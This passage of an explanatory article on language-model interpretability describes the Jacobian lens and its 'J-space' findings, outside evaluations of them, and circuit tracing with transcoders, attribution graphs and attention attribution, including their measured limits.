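But sometimes we want to know the intermediate steps, not just the final prediction. The Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared the two lenses on a prompt whose answer, "red", depended on first identifying Mars. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" below 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onwards, with "Mars" lower in its rankings, if it appeared at all. Because the tuned lens is trained to predict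 the final output from earlier layers, it mostly missed the intermediate step.

### The Jacobian lens

The paper's own method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), estimates how a change to an activation would change the model's output, and averages that effect over many texts. Suppose we add a small vector d to the activation at layer ℓ and token t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at that token. Because attention carries information forwards, it also alters the final vectors at later tokens. If the change is small enough, its effect at token t′ is

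change in h_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) · d

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of slopes. The entry in row i and column j is how much the i-th number of the final vector rises per unit added to the j-th number of the earlier activation.

Every prompt and every pair of tokens has its own Jacobian. The J-lens uses their average:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over many prompts, all tokens t, and all tokens t′ from t onwards

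J-lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J_ℓ h))

If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues averaged across 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, but ten were enough to beat the other two lenses at finding intermediate steps.

Averaging a direction's effects over many prompts separates the words a model could output from the word it is about to output. Suppose a direction represents spiders. In a prompt about counting legs, one unit of this direction might raise the score of "spider" by 1 and the score of "eight" by 3. In a prompt about catching flies, it might raise "spider" by 1 and "web" by 3. The largest effect in each prompt is on the word that fits the context, but if that word were different in each of 1,000 prompts, the average effect would be 1 for "spider" and only 0.003 for each of the others.

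The J-lens is therefore the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, which the researchers consider an advantage. They also built six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out a known concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found the concept most reliably in all six sets, though it was only modestly better than the logit lens in two of them.

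One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens showed "spider". The researchers then measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activations contained, swapped the two amounts, and changed nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In a set of 50 similar prompts, swapping the unspoken concept for a random alternative produced the answer that fit the alternative 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

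The model seems to use the concept "spider" to find the answer "eight", because exchanging the concepts took effect at earlier layers than exchanging the answers. If the "spider" direction had simply contained some of the "eight" direction, both exchanges should have taken effect at the same layers.

### The J-space and its size

Each token in the vocabulary has one J-lens vector per layer, which is a row of U · J_ℓ. A model like Llama 3.1 8B would have about 128,000 of these vectors per layer in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so sums of enough of them could rebuild any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built from at most k J-lens vectors with positive strengths, where k is usually no more than 25.

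The three triangle directions from the superposition example show the effect of the limit k. With k = 1, the J-space would be three rays, one along each direction. The closest point to the activation (1, 1) is (1, 0), on the ray for A. This point is the activation's J-space component, with half of the activation's squared length, and the remainder is (0, 1). With k = 2, sums of two directions reach every point in the plane, so there is never a remainder. The measured size of the J-space therefore depends partly on k, and the J-space is not a separate compartment of the model.

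To choose k, the researchers rebuilt activations from more and more J-lens vectors until adding another helped less than adding a random direction. In the layers where the lens gave meaningful readings, the median stopping point was about 25 vectors. With that many, the J-lens vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained. The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Qwen3.6-27B explained about 71% of the variance with around 64 entries. The models and texts were different, but the gap is too large to come from those differences alone.

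The J-space also has little content in much of the model. In Sonnet 4.5, the readings are mostly noise until about 38% of the way through the layers. From there to about 92%, they contain concepts that persist from token to token. In the last few layers, they switch to the word the model is about to output. With every layer weighted equally, the J-space accounts for at most about 5% of the variance in the whole residual stream.

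The noise in the early layers could be a fault of the lens, but one test that doesn't use the lens also found a change near 38% of the way through the layers. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]" and replaced the country's starting vector with a mixture of the vectors for two countries. In early layers, the activation shifted smoothly as they changed the proportions. From about 38% onwards, it stayed close to the activation for one country until the proportions reached a threshold, then switched to the other.

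Twenty-five active vectors can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because several may be near-synonyms or the same word in different languages. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had already read were among the top J-lens readings at any moment across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in a single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list appeared in the top readings by the time the model had read the first few, including animals it hadn't reached yet. It seems to have represented the category "animals" through the many words that belong to it.

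If Llama 3.1 8B had a J-space of similar proportions, listing 25 words per token in each of 17 of its 32 layers would take 425,000 words for a 1,000-token prompt. That list would be about a quarter as long as the list of SAE entries, and its words would need no separate labels, but it would cover far less of the internal state.

### Splitting a concept in two

A small share of the variance can still matter a lot, as in the earlier example where an activation's second number held the answer to a question. To find out whether this is true of the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representations of concepts into two parts and tested each separately.

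Researchers got a vector for each concept by recording Sonnet 4.5's activation just before it answered "Tell me about" that concept, then subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then found the combination of 16 J-lens vectors that best approximated the concept vector. This combination, called the J-space component, accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance.

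The researchers tested whether they could change what the model said it was thinking of. For example, they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer", and swapping it for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". They repeated this across 14 categories, using different vectors for the swap, and counted how often the new item was among the model's five most likely answers.

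| Vectors exchanged | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

When the researchers also held the relevant J-lens readings at their original values throughout the run, the remainder had no effect. The little influence it had without this step must have come from putting the concept into the J-space at a later layer.

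The comparison is less lopsided than it sounds, because the researchers scaled all the changes to the same size. In the original concept vectors, the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space component. The experiment shows that the model's report is much more sensitive to J-space directions than to the remainder, but not how the two parts would compare at their natural strengths. This sensitivity is also unsurprising, since the J-lens is defined to find directions that affect what the model says.

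The same split is more informative on reasoning problems. For 90 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the researchers averaged activations from other prompts that implied the same step, then split the resulting vectors into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component held roughly 10 to 15% of the variance. Swapping it for the component from a different step changed the model's top answer to match the new step in 61% of cases, about as often as swapping pure J-lens vectors did. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, or 6% when the relevant J-lens readings were held fixed.

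This larger effect matters for a full description because later layers can apparently use information outside the J-space to produce the word inside it. Someone who recorded only the J-space would see the word appear but not what produced it.

The model's weights help explain how such a small component can have so much influence. In the middle layers, the next MLP responds up to about ten times as strongly to a J-lens vector as to a random vector of the same length. It does not respond to the output directions of individual neurons with similarly increased strength.

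However, the model does not always use the word in the J-space. In 192 trials, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another and asked for a related fact, such as a country's capital. The answer changed to match the swap in only 76 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, it changed in 42 of the 48 country trials and in none of the number trials. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens vectors for number words don't match the directions the model uses.

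### Which abilities need the J-space?

Gurnee and colleagues tested what the rest of the state can do without the J-space by removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for any word that the unaltered model ranked among its ten most likely outputs, so that the removal would disrupt the model's reasoning rather than its ability to say the answer. The table groups their results by type of task.

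| Task given to Sonnet 4.5 | Effect of removing the J-space directions |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, sentiment, judging grammar, finding the odd one out | Almost none |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Almost none |
| Questions with an unwritten intermediate step | Accuracy falls to near zero with the heaviest removal |
| Trivia without answer choices, analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets, simple ciphers | Falls well below an intact Haiku 4.5 |
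| School mathematics | Much less harm when the model writes out its steps |

Ordinary text prediction also changed much less than multi-step reasoning. Where it did change, the altered model wrote plausible but generic text. For instance, it could no longer use the unstated topic of a medical paper to predict the next word. The mathematics result suggests that when the model writes down intermediate steps, it doesn't have to hold them in the J-space.

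The line between the two groups isn't entirely clear. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space, but the model did much worse on trivia questions. In most of the tasks where it still did well, it could choose from a few options or find the answer in the text, so part of the difference may be between recognising an answer and producing one.

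Gurnee and colleagues describe the surviving abilities as "automatic", by analogy with things people do without thinking. They also suggest that "automatic" could be defined as not needing the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would then be true by definition. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks will need it.

### What lies outside it

The clearest evidence about the rest of the state comes from tasks that use the same information in different ways. Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage that never named its language. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model said the passage was in French, and its example of a famous author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

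"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings in all of these tasks, whether or not the exchange affected the result. Someone reading the list of words therefore couldn't tell whether the model was using that word for the task.

A model can also use a concept that doesn't appear in the J-lens readings. The researchers showed the model text with line breaks at a regular width and asked it to continue. It broke its own lines at about the right place, which required some measure of their length, but no numbers appeared in the readings. Changing any readings of numbers in the forties to numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and the same change moved its answer from 46 to 65.

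The two parts of the state can even seem to contradict each other. When the model was told to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose in the J-lens readings, but a separate measure of the programming language, taken from the rest of the activations, hardly moved. Real Python code moved that measure strongly. A description that included only the J-space might therefore name the wrong language for the code the model was reading.

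The researchers used an SAE to roughly inventory everything else. They projected each dictionary entry through the J-lens and checked whether it pointed clearly to a few words. At most layers, few entries did. After the researchers excluded entries that mainly drive the next output, the share peaked at about 15% of the dictionary. The entries least connected to particular words were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping, such as the loop variable in code that counts down, or the first digit of a page range in an academic citation.

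Some steps of the model's reasoning also happen outside the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in the right order. But replacing the 4 or the 17 with another number in the J-space had almost no effect on the answer. The model seems to have done the first addition elsewhere and put only the result into the J-space.

The J-space briefly summarizes content that matters for reasoning, but leaves out most of the processing that produces it. For a complete description, other methods would still have to explain just as much of the state. The J-space does give researchers a reason to treat some variance as more important when they decide what to explain first.

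### What a list of words leaves out

The J-lens has vectors only for concepts that can be written as a single token. In a transcript about blackmail, it could show only the fragment "black", and it splits "prompt injection" into two entries that the reader has to combine. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this limit explains some of the failed exchanges.

In the first of two extensions, they had Claude write passages that would naturally continue with a particular word, for each of about 12,700 common words. They then found each word's direction from the average activation at the end of its passages. This worked for longer words. Exchanging "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, this method sometimes skipped to the answer.

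The second extension trains a model to write short phrases whose directions together rebuild as much of the activation as possible. On a prompt about a dangerous dose of a painkiller, it produced "this dosage be toxic and that's dangerous!" before Haiku 4.5 began its reply. On average, its phrases explained 31% of the variance after a rescaling that gives every direction equal variance. Because of that rescaling, this figure isn't comparable with the 10% for the J-space.

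The J-lens doesn't show how concepts fit together, a second limit that longer phrases help with. From the words "spider", "legs" and "eight", a reader can't tell whether the model represents a spider as having eight legs, or eight spiders. A list of such words therefore falls well short of the thought log that Chalmers proposes.

At some tokens and layers, the top words made no sense to the researchers. They don't know whether these words are noise, reflect a concept without a single-token name, or mean something the researchers failed to recognise, and they haven't measured how often this happens. It's also unclear whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or store such content in a form that an average over all the later layers can't capture. The researchers also don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

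A comparison with natural language autoencoders (NLAs) shows how hard it is to tell what the word lists miss. An AI agent investigated six transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6, using either NLA explanations or J-lens words to check 18 claims about what the model was representing. The J-lens did about as well as the NLA on four transcripts and worse on two. In one of those two, Opus replied in Russian to an English message. According to the NLA, Opus represented the user as Russian from the start of the message, but the J-lens showed nothing specifically Russian before the word "vodka". The information may have been outside the J-space, or the NLA may have invented it. The test can't show which, because the answers it counted as correct came from the earlier NLA study.

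### Outside tests and commentary

*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, applied the logit lens and the J-lens to Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first at layers 22 to 24. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This is a single example, close to one from the original paper, but it suggests the method also works on a small model from another company.

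The J-lens scored lower in a larger test. De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran the J-lens on Qwen3.6-27B, using prompts that Gurnee's team had released, and compared it with an NLA and their own metamodel, the MAEM. They counted a success if the unstated concept appeared in any of eight texts from a metamodel, or among the J-lens's top ten tokens at each layer they read.

| Method | Unstated theme of a passage | Unstated step in a factual question |
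|---|---|---|
| J-lens, one layer | 11% | 21% |
| J-lens, eight layers | 16% | 41% |
| MAEM | 28% | 50% |
| NLA | 48% | 82% |

The NLA benefits from its longer explanations and may have guessed some of the missing steps. The J-lens does much better when it reads several layers, probably because concepts appear in its readings at different layers, but it still missed most of the concepts in both sets. The study isn't fully independent, because both supervisors work at Anthropic and one, Euan Ong, co-wrote the J-lens paper.

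The same study weakens the evidence that models can control the J-space on request. In one of Gurnee's experiments, Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and the J-lens showed "orange". But mentioning a topic in the prompt had nearly as much effect as telling the model to focus on it. On Qwen, the MAEM named the topic in 57% of cases after a mention and only 24% after an instruction to focus. The readings may partly reflect which words the prompt makes prominent.

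The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness. According to *J-Space*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache see strong evidence in the paper for one functional component of consciousness, the availability of information for flexible use. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

Anthropic has released code for the J-lens, and anyone can try it on open models on the website Neuronpedia. The tests on Gemma and Qwen measured how well it finds concepts. They did not repeat the measurements of the J-space's size, the experiments that split concepts in two, or the removal of J-space directions. These are the main evidence that a small part of the state plays such a large role.

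## Can the computation be described as well as the contents?

Lists of features, prose explanations and J-lens words describe what an activation contains, but not how the model got from one activation to the next. Suppose a model is completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In an early layer, our list contains "Dallas" and "capital". A middle layer adds "Texas", and a late layer adds "Austin". The model may have computed "Texas" from "Dallas" and then used "Texas" to compute "Austin". Or it may have computed "Austin" directly from "Dallas" and "capital", without any later layer using "Texas". The lists would be identical in both cases, but removing "Texas" from the middle layer's activation would change the answer only in the first.

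The most developed way to tell such cases apart is to replace the model's MLPs with an interpretable substitute and trace the computation through the substitute. This has worked for some prompts, including this one. But in the method's main test, the substitute predicted the same next token as the original model only half the time, and the method gave its developers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

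### From autoencoders to transcoders

A transcoder has the same two halves as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding an activation. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a 2026 paper that uses transcoders on Qwen3 models, writes the standard version as

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

MLP output ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the MLP's input and z is a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Each feature detects something in the input and adds something to the output, so it describes a step of the computation. For example, one feature might detect "Dallas" and add "Texas".

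A transcoder is easier to analyse than the MLP it replaces. Suppose an MLP neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the strengths of two input features. If both are 1, the neuron outputs 1, and removing either feature reduces the output to 0. Each feature seems responsible for the whole output, so the credit adds up to 2 instead of 1. Tracing how one SAE feature affects another in the next layer requires resolving this problem across thousands of neurons. A transcoder feature has only one threshold, and the input to that threshold is a sum of contributions.

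Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, used cross-layer transcoders. In these, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the lists of feature strengths at each layer, then

MLP output at layer ℓ ≈ W₁→ℓ a₁ + W₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Wℓ→ℓ aℓ

Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

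The extra connections make the description shorter, because models often strengthen the same information in layer after layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced them all to features in layer 1. But the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other in turn, which the cross-layer version hides. If the original model does this too, the shorter description is wrong about how the model works.

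### The replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku and for a small research model with 18 layers. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, and the largest for the research model had 10 million. They built a replacement model by substituting a transcoder's output for every MLP's output and letting attention run as usual.

In the main test, the 18-layer model and its replacement had the same most likely next token on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, much of which is easy to predict. Like loss recovered, the test doesn't measure how the two models rank the other tokens.

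Because errors build up from layer to layer, the researchers make a local replacement model for each prompt they study, with two changes:

- They record the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's output at every layer and token, and add it back as a constant.
- They freeze the attention patterns, which are the weights that each head gives to the tokens it attends to. They also freeze the numbers that the normalisation steps divide by. Both keep the values they had when the original model read the prompt.

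The local replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the transcoder is good, because the constants would produce it even if the transcoder always output zero.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model computed one output token. It has four kinds of nodes: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors that the researchers added back, and the likeliest output tokens. An edge is the direct effect of one node on another:

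edge from s to t = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight combines every route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 3 from a "Dallas" feature (a strength of 5 times a weight of 0.6), 1 from a "state" feature and 1 from an error node. Its total input is 5, three-fifths of which comes from "Dallas".

Error nodes represent the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. Nobody can label them, and they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

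Computing the graph is fast. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a 2026 paper that applies the method to Qwen3, reports times from a few seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model. Reading the graph is harder, because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune it. They ignore the signs of the edges and rescale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. A path's strength is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths between them. If A is the table of shares, the table of total influence is

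B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A² covers paths of two steps, A³ paths of three, and so on. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges.

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers label the features and put those with similar roles into groups called supernodes. They do this by hand because no automatic method worked well enough.

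### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin".

In the simplified graph, "Dallas" features increase the activity of "Texas" features. Features for the word "capital" do the same for a group the researchers labelled "say a capital", which makes the model more likely to output the name of a capital. "Texas" and "say a capital" both feed into "say Austin". The graph also has a path from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that skips "Texas". So it contains the mechanisms from both of the explanations we started with, working in parallel.

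To find out whether the original model works this way, the researchers changed groups of features in Haiku itself.

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" fell, "say a capital" hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" fell, and "Texas" hardly changed |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Haiku's completions were no longer capitals |
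| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Haiku answered "Sacramento" |

The California features came from a second prompt, which mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. The last result is the most convincing, because features from one prompt had the predicted effect in another. That would be hard to explain if "Texas" were only a by-product.

The interventions are blunt, however. To suppress a group, the researchers pushed its features past zero to a negative multiple of their original strength. Smaller changes often don't alter the output, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is also automatic. With attention frozen, the same weights that produced an edge also determine one feature's direct effect on the next, so only the indirect effects and the final output test the graph.

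### How much the graphs leave out

The replacement score is one of two scores that measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. It is the share of influence on the output that we can trace all the way back to the prompt. For example, the output might get 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, while the feature gets 75% of its input from a token in the prompt and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60.

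The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence. The output has weight 1 and a share of 0.8, and the feature has weight 0.8 and a share of 0.75, so the score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1.8 = 0.78.

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for a graph of the 18-layer model completing "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, so 39% of the influence started at error nodes. Ordinary transcoders scored nearly as high for completeness, at 0.78, but only 0.37 for replacement. With these, most inputs to the important nodes had an explanation, but few chains of explanation reached the prompt. These figures come from one example, before pruning. Pruning lowers the scores because the discarded nodes count as errors. On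 another prompt, reducing the graph from 236 nodes to 55 cut its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

Later improvements to the architecture have been modest. *Cross-Layer TopK*, a 2026 paper, sets one limit on the number of active features across all layers instead of giving each layer a fixed number. With 360 active features per token, this raised the replacement score by an average of 0.04 and completeness by an average of 0.008 over 100 prompts.

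Graphs work worst on unusual text. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled capitals and misspelt words, the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

Low error wouldn't guarantee a correct account, because a substitute could produce the right MLP outputs on familiar text by a different method. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the original model and the local replacement model and compared the effects. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and the gap grew with each further layer. The largest transcoders, which reconstruct activations best, did slightly worse on this test than smaller ones.

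Transcoders may also find less new structure than they seem to. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, a 2026 paper, argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". It builds replacement models from the original MLP neurons, keeping only the most active ones and adding a small learned correction. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons worked clearly worse than transcoders, but they set the less active neurons to zero without any correction.

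Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, though they say this is difficult to quantify. They are also judging a method they built themselves. A satisfying graph is still incomplete, and they say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### What frozen attention hides

The largest gap is in explaining attention. Because the method freezes the attention patterns, a graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the attention head attended to the token the information came from.

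Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which means that the model produced "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. But "visiting" and "sad" also appeared earlier, so this doesn't explain how the model picked out the word that had followed "Aunt".

For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that Haiku answered "B" because of the letter B beside 1945. It leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases like this.

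Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, proposed a way to fill the gap. The queries and keys that a head compares are linear functions of the residual stream, so if we can write the residual stream as a sum of features, the attention score splits into a sum over pairs:

score = sum of (strength of feature i at the query token) × (strength of feature j at the key token) × (the head's weight for that pair)

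plus terms for the bias and the reconstruction error. Suppose a query token has a "Mary" feature of strength 2, and a key token has a "word after Mary" feature of strength 3. If the head's weight for this pair is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score.

For Aunt Sally, this revealed two steps. First, some heads at "Sally" attend to a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." and copy it over, which marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Then heads at the second "Aunt" attend to "Sally" because it is a name, and specifically the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and suggested typical aunt names instead. They had to do this for 3 to 10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensate, as they did in the Mary-and-John circuit. When they froze the other heads'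 attention, fewer than half as many were enough.

On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to tokens with "correct answer" features. The researchers could change the model's answer by weakening these features at B and adding them at A or C.

Knowing why a head attended to a token is only useful if we also know which head carried the information. This is hard to work out when two transcoder features are several layers apart. In a model with 32 heads per layer, information can cross each layer through any head or skip attention, which gives 33 options per layer. Over five layers there are about 39 million routes, not counting the different tokens the information could pass through.

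Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing SAE features between all the layers, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But this loses the main advantage of transcoders. The effects of features through an MLP are no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for the exact prompt studied.

The method also explains a head's scores rather than its attention pattern. A token gets most of the attention only if its score is higher than the others, so a full explanation must include why the head didn't attend to other tokens. The researchers have the other tokens' scores but must search them by hand.

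A full listing for a 1,000-token prompt would contain more than a trillion feature pairs. The Llama Scope SAEs use 50 active features per token, which makes 2,500 pairs for each attention score, and Llama 3.1 8B computes about half a billion scores for a prompt of that length. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for a more compact description in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They divide the space in which a head compares queries and keys into a few interpretable parts, each with only a few dimensions.

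### Replacing attention as well

Another option is to replace attention layers with a trained substitute, as is done with MLPs. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a substitute called Lorsa, which has many simple heads, only a few of which are active at a time. They did this because attention may have its own kind of superposition, with one behaviour spread across several heads and each head involved in several behaviours.

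In the 2025 version of the paper, the team combined Lorsa with transcoders to replace both parts of each layer of a two-layer transformer. They got a clear graph of how the model continues repeated sequences, the same kind of behaviour as in the Aunt Sally example. They found little else, which they attributed to the small model's limited abilities.

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since built what it calls complete replacement models for Qwen3-1.7B. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the graphs show attention units as nodes alongside the transcoder features. Anyone can generate these graphs on the site, and the published examples include the Dallas prompt. "Complete" means that both attention and MLPs have substitutes, but these are imperfect, and the substitute for attention adds its own reconstruction errors. Kamath and colleagues tried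 two methods that replaced attention layers or rebuilt their outputs, and rejected both because the errors built up until error nodes dominated the graphs.

### Are circuits consistent and specific?

Suppose we had accurate circuits for many prompts. To learn from them how a model does a task in general, we would want the circuits for different examples of the task to be similar, and to differ from the circuits for other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both properties on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, Boolean logic, science questions and the Mary-and-John sentences.

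They first scored how much each part of the model contributed to the answer on 1,000 examples per task. The top 10% of parts formed the circuit for each example, and the task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of those circuits. They then set every part of the task's circuit to zero and measured how much accuracy fell on 200 new examples. They did this twice, once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the parts, and once with single MLP neurons. They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate each part's effect without running the model separately for each part.

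| | Heads and whole MLPs | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Parts per model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 89% (EAP-IG), 78% (RelP) | 4% (EAP-IG), 4.5% (RelP) |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points (EAP-IG), 5.4 points (RelP) | Much larger |

The circuits made of heads and MLPs were consistent but hardly specific, mainly because the same MLPs appear in nearly every circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, MLPs are about 4% of the parts but up to 41% of a circuit. Removing the addition circuit, for example, would probably harm addition only slightly more than removing the circuit for an unrelated task. The neuron circuits were specific but not consistent, since a typical example shared very few of its neurons with other examples of the same task.

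The scoring method affected which parts were in a circuit more than it should. Li and Subramani measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of parts they share divided by the number that appear in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. In this comparison, the circuits therefore depended more on the method than on the task.

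Circuits may still be meaningful despite this. Removing a task's circuit usually did more harm than removing a random set of similar parts, although not for Boolean logic. Different neurons might also do the same job in different examples, which would make the circuits look inconsistent. Features were supposed to solve this problem by providing units between single neurons and whole MLPs, but the paper's preliminary results suggest that circuits made of features aren't both consistent and specific either.

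### From many graphs to one account

A collection of attribution graphs has similar problems. Each graph depends on attention patterns and errors specific to one prompt, and the features also change between prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them. They found none, and features became more specialised as the transcoders grew. If twelve graphs use different features to produce the same word, a researcher has to work out that they describe one mechanism.

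Graphs also leave out inactive features, which can be essential. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and these are active by default when a user asks one. Features for a well-known person such as Michael Jordan suppress them. A graph for a question about Jordan doesn't show the suppressed features, so it misses part of why the model answered. The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", a method that works if you already know what to compare.

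In principle, researchers could use the replacement model to describe the computation without relying on particular prompts, because its features are connected by "virtual weights" that are the same for every input. The virtual weight from one feature to another measures how strongly the directions the first adds to the residual stream match the direction the second reads. Together, the virtual weights would form a wiring diagram of the replacement model, but not necessarily of the original model. Other researchers try to decompose the original model's weights directly.

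The main obstacle is interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has some connection, even if the two features are never active in the same text. Ameisen and colleagues checked a sample of connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together.

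To filter these out, they multiply each virtual weight V by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = V × (average of aᵢaⱼ) / (average of aⱼ)

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the strengths of the source and the target. If V is 2 but the features never appear together, the adjusted weight is 0. If V is only 0.1 but the ratio is 5, it is 0.5. For a feature that makes the model say the name of a game, this brought many sensible connections to the top of the list. But it also discards a connection that matters, when one feature always prevents another from becoming active. The two never appear together, so their adjusted weight is 0 as well.

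Virtual weights also cover only the direct route through the residual stream. Effects through attention depend on where the heads attend, which varies with the prompt. *HeadVis*, by Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), is an interactive tool for investigating individual attention heads, but it does not provide a set of fixed connections.

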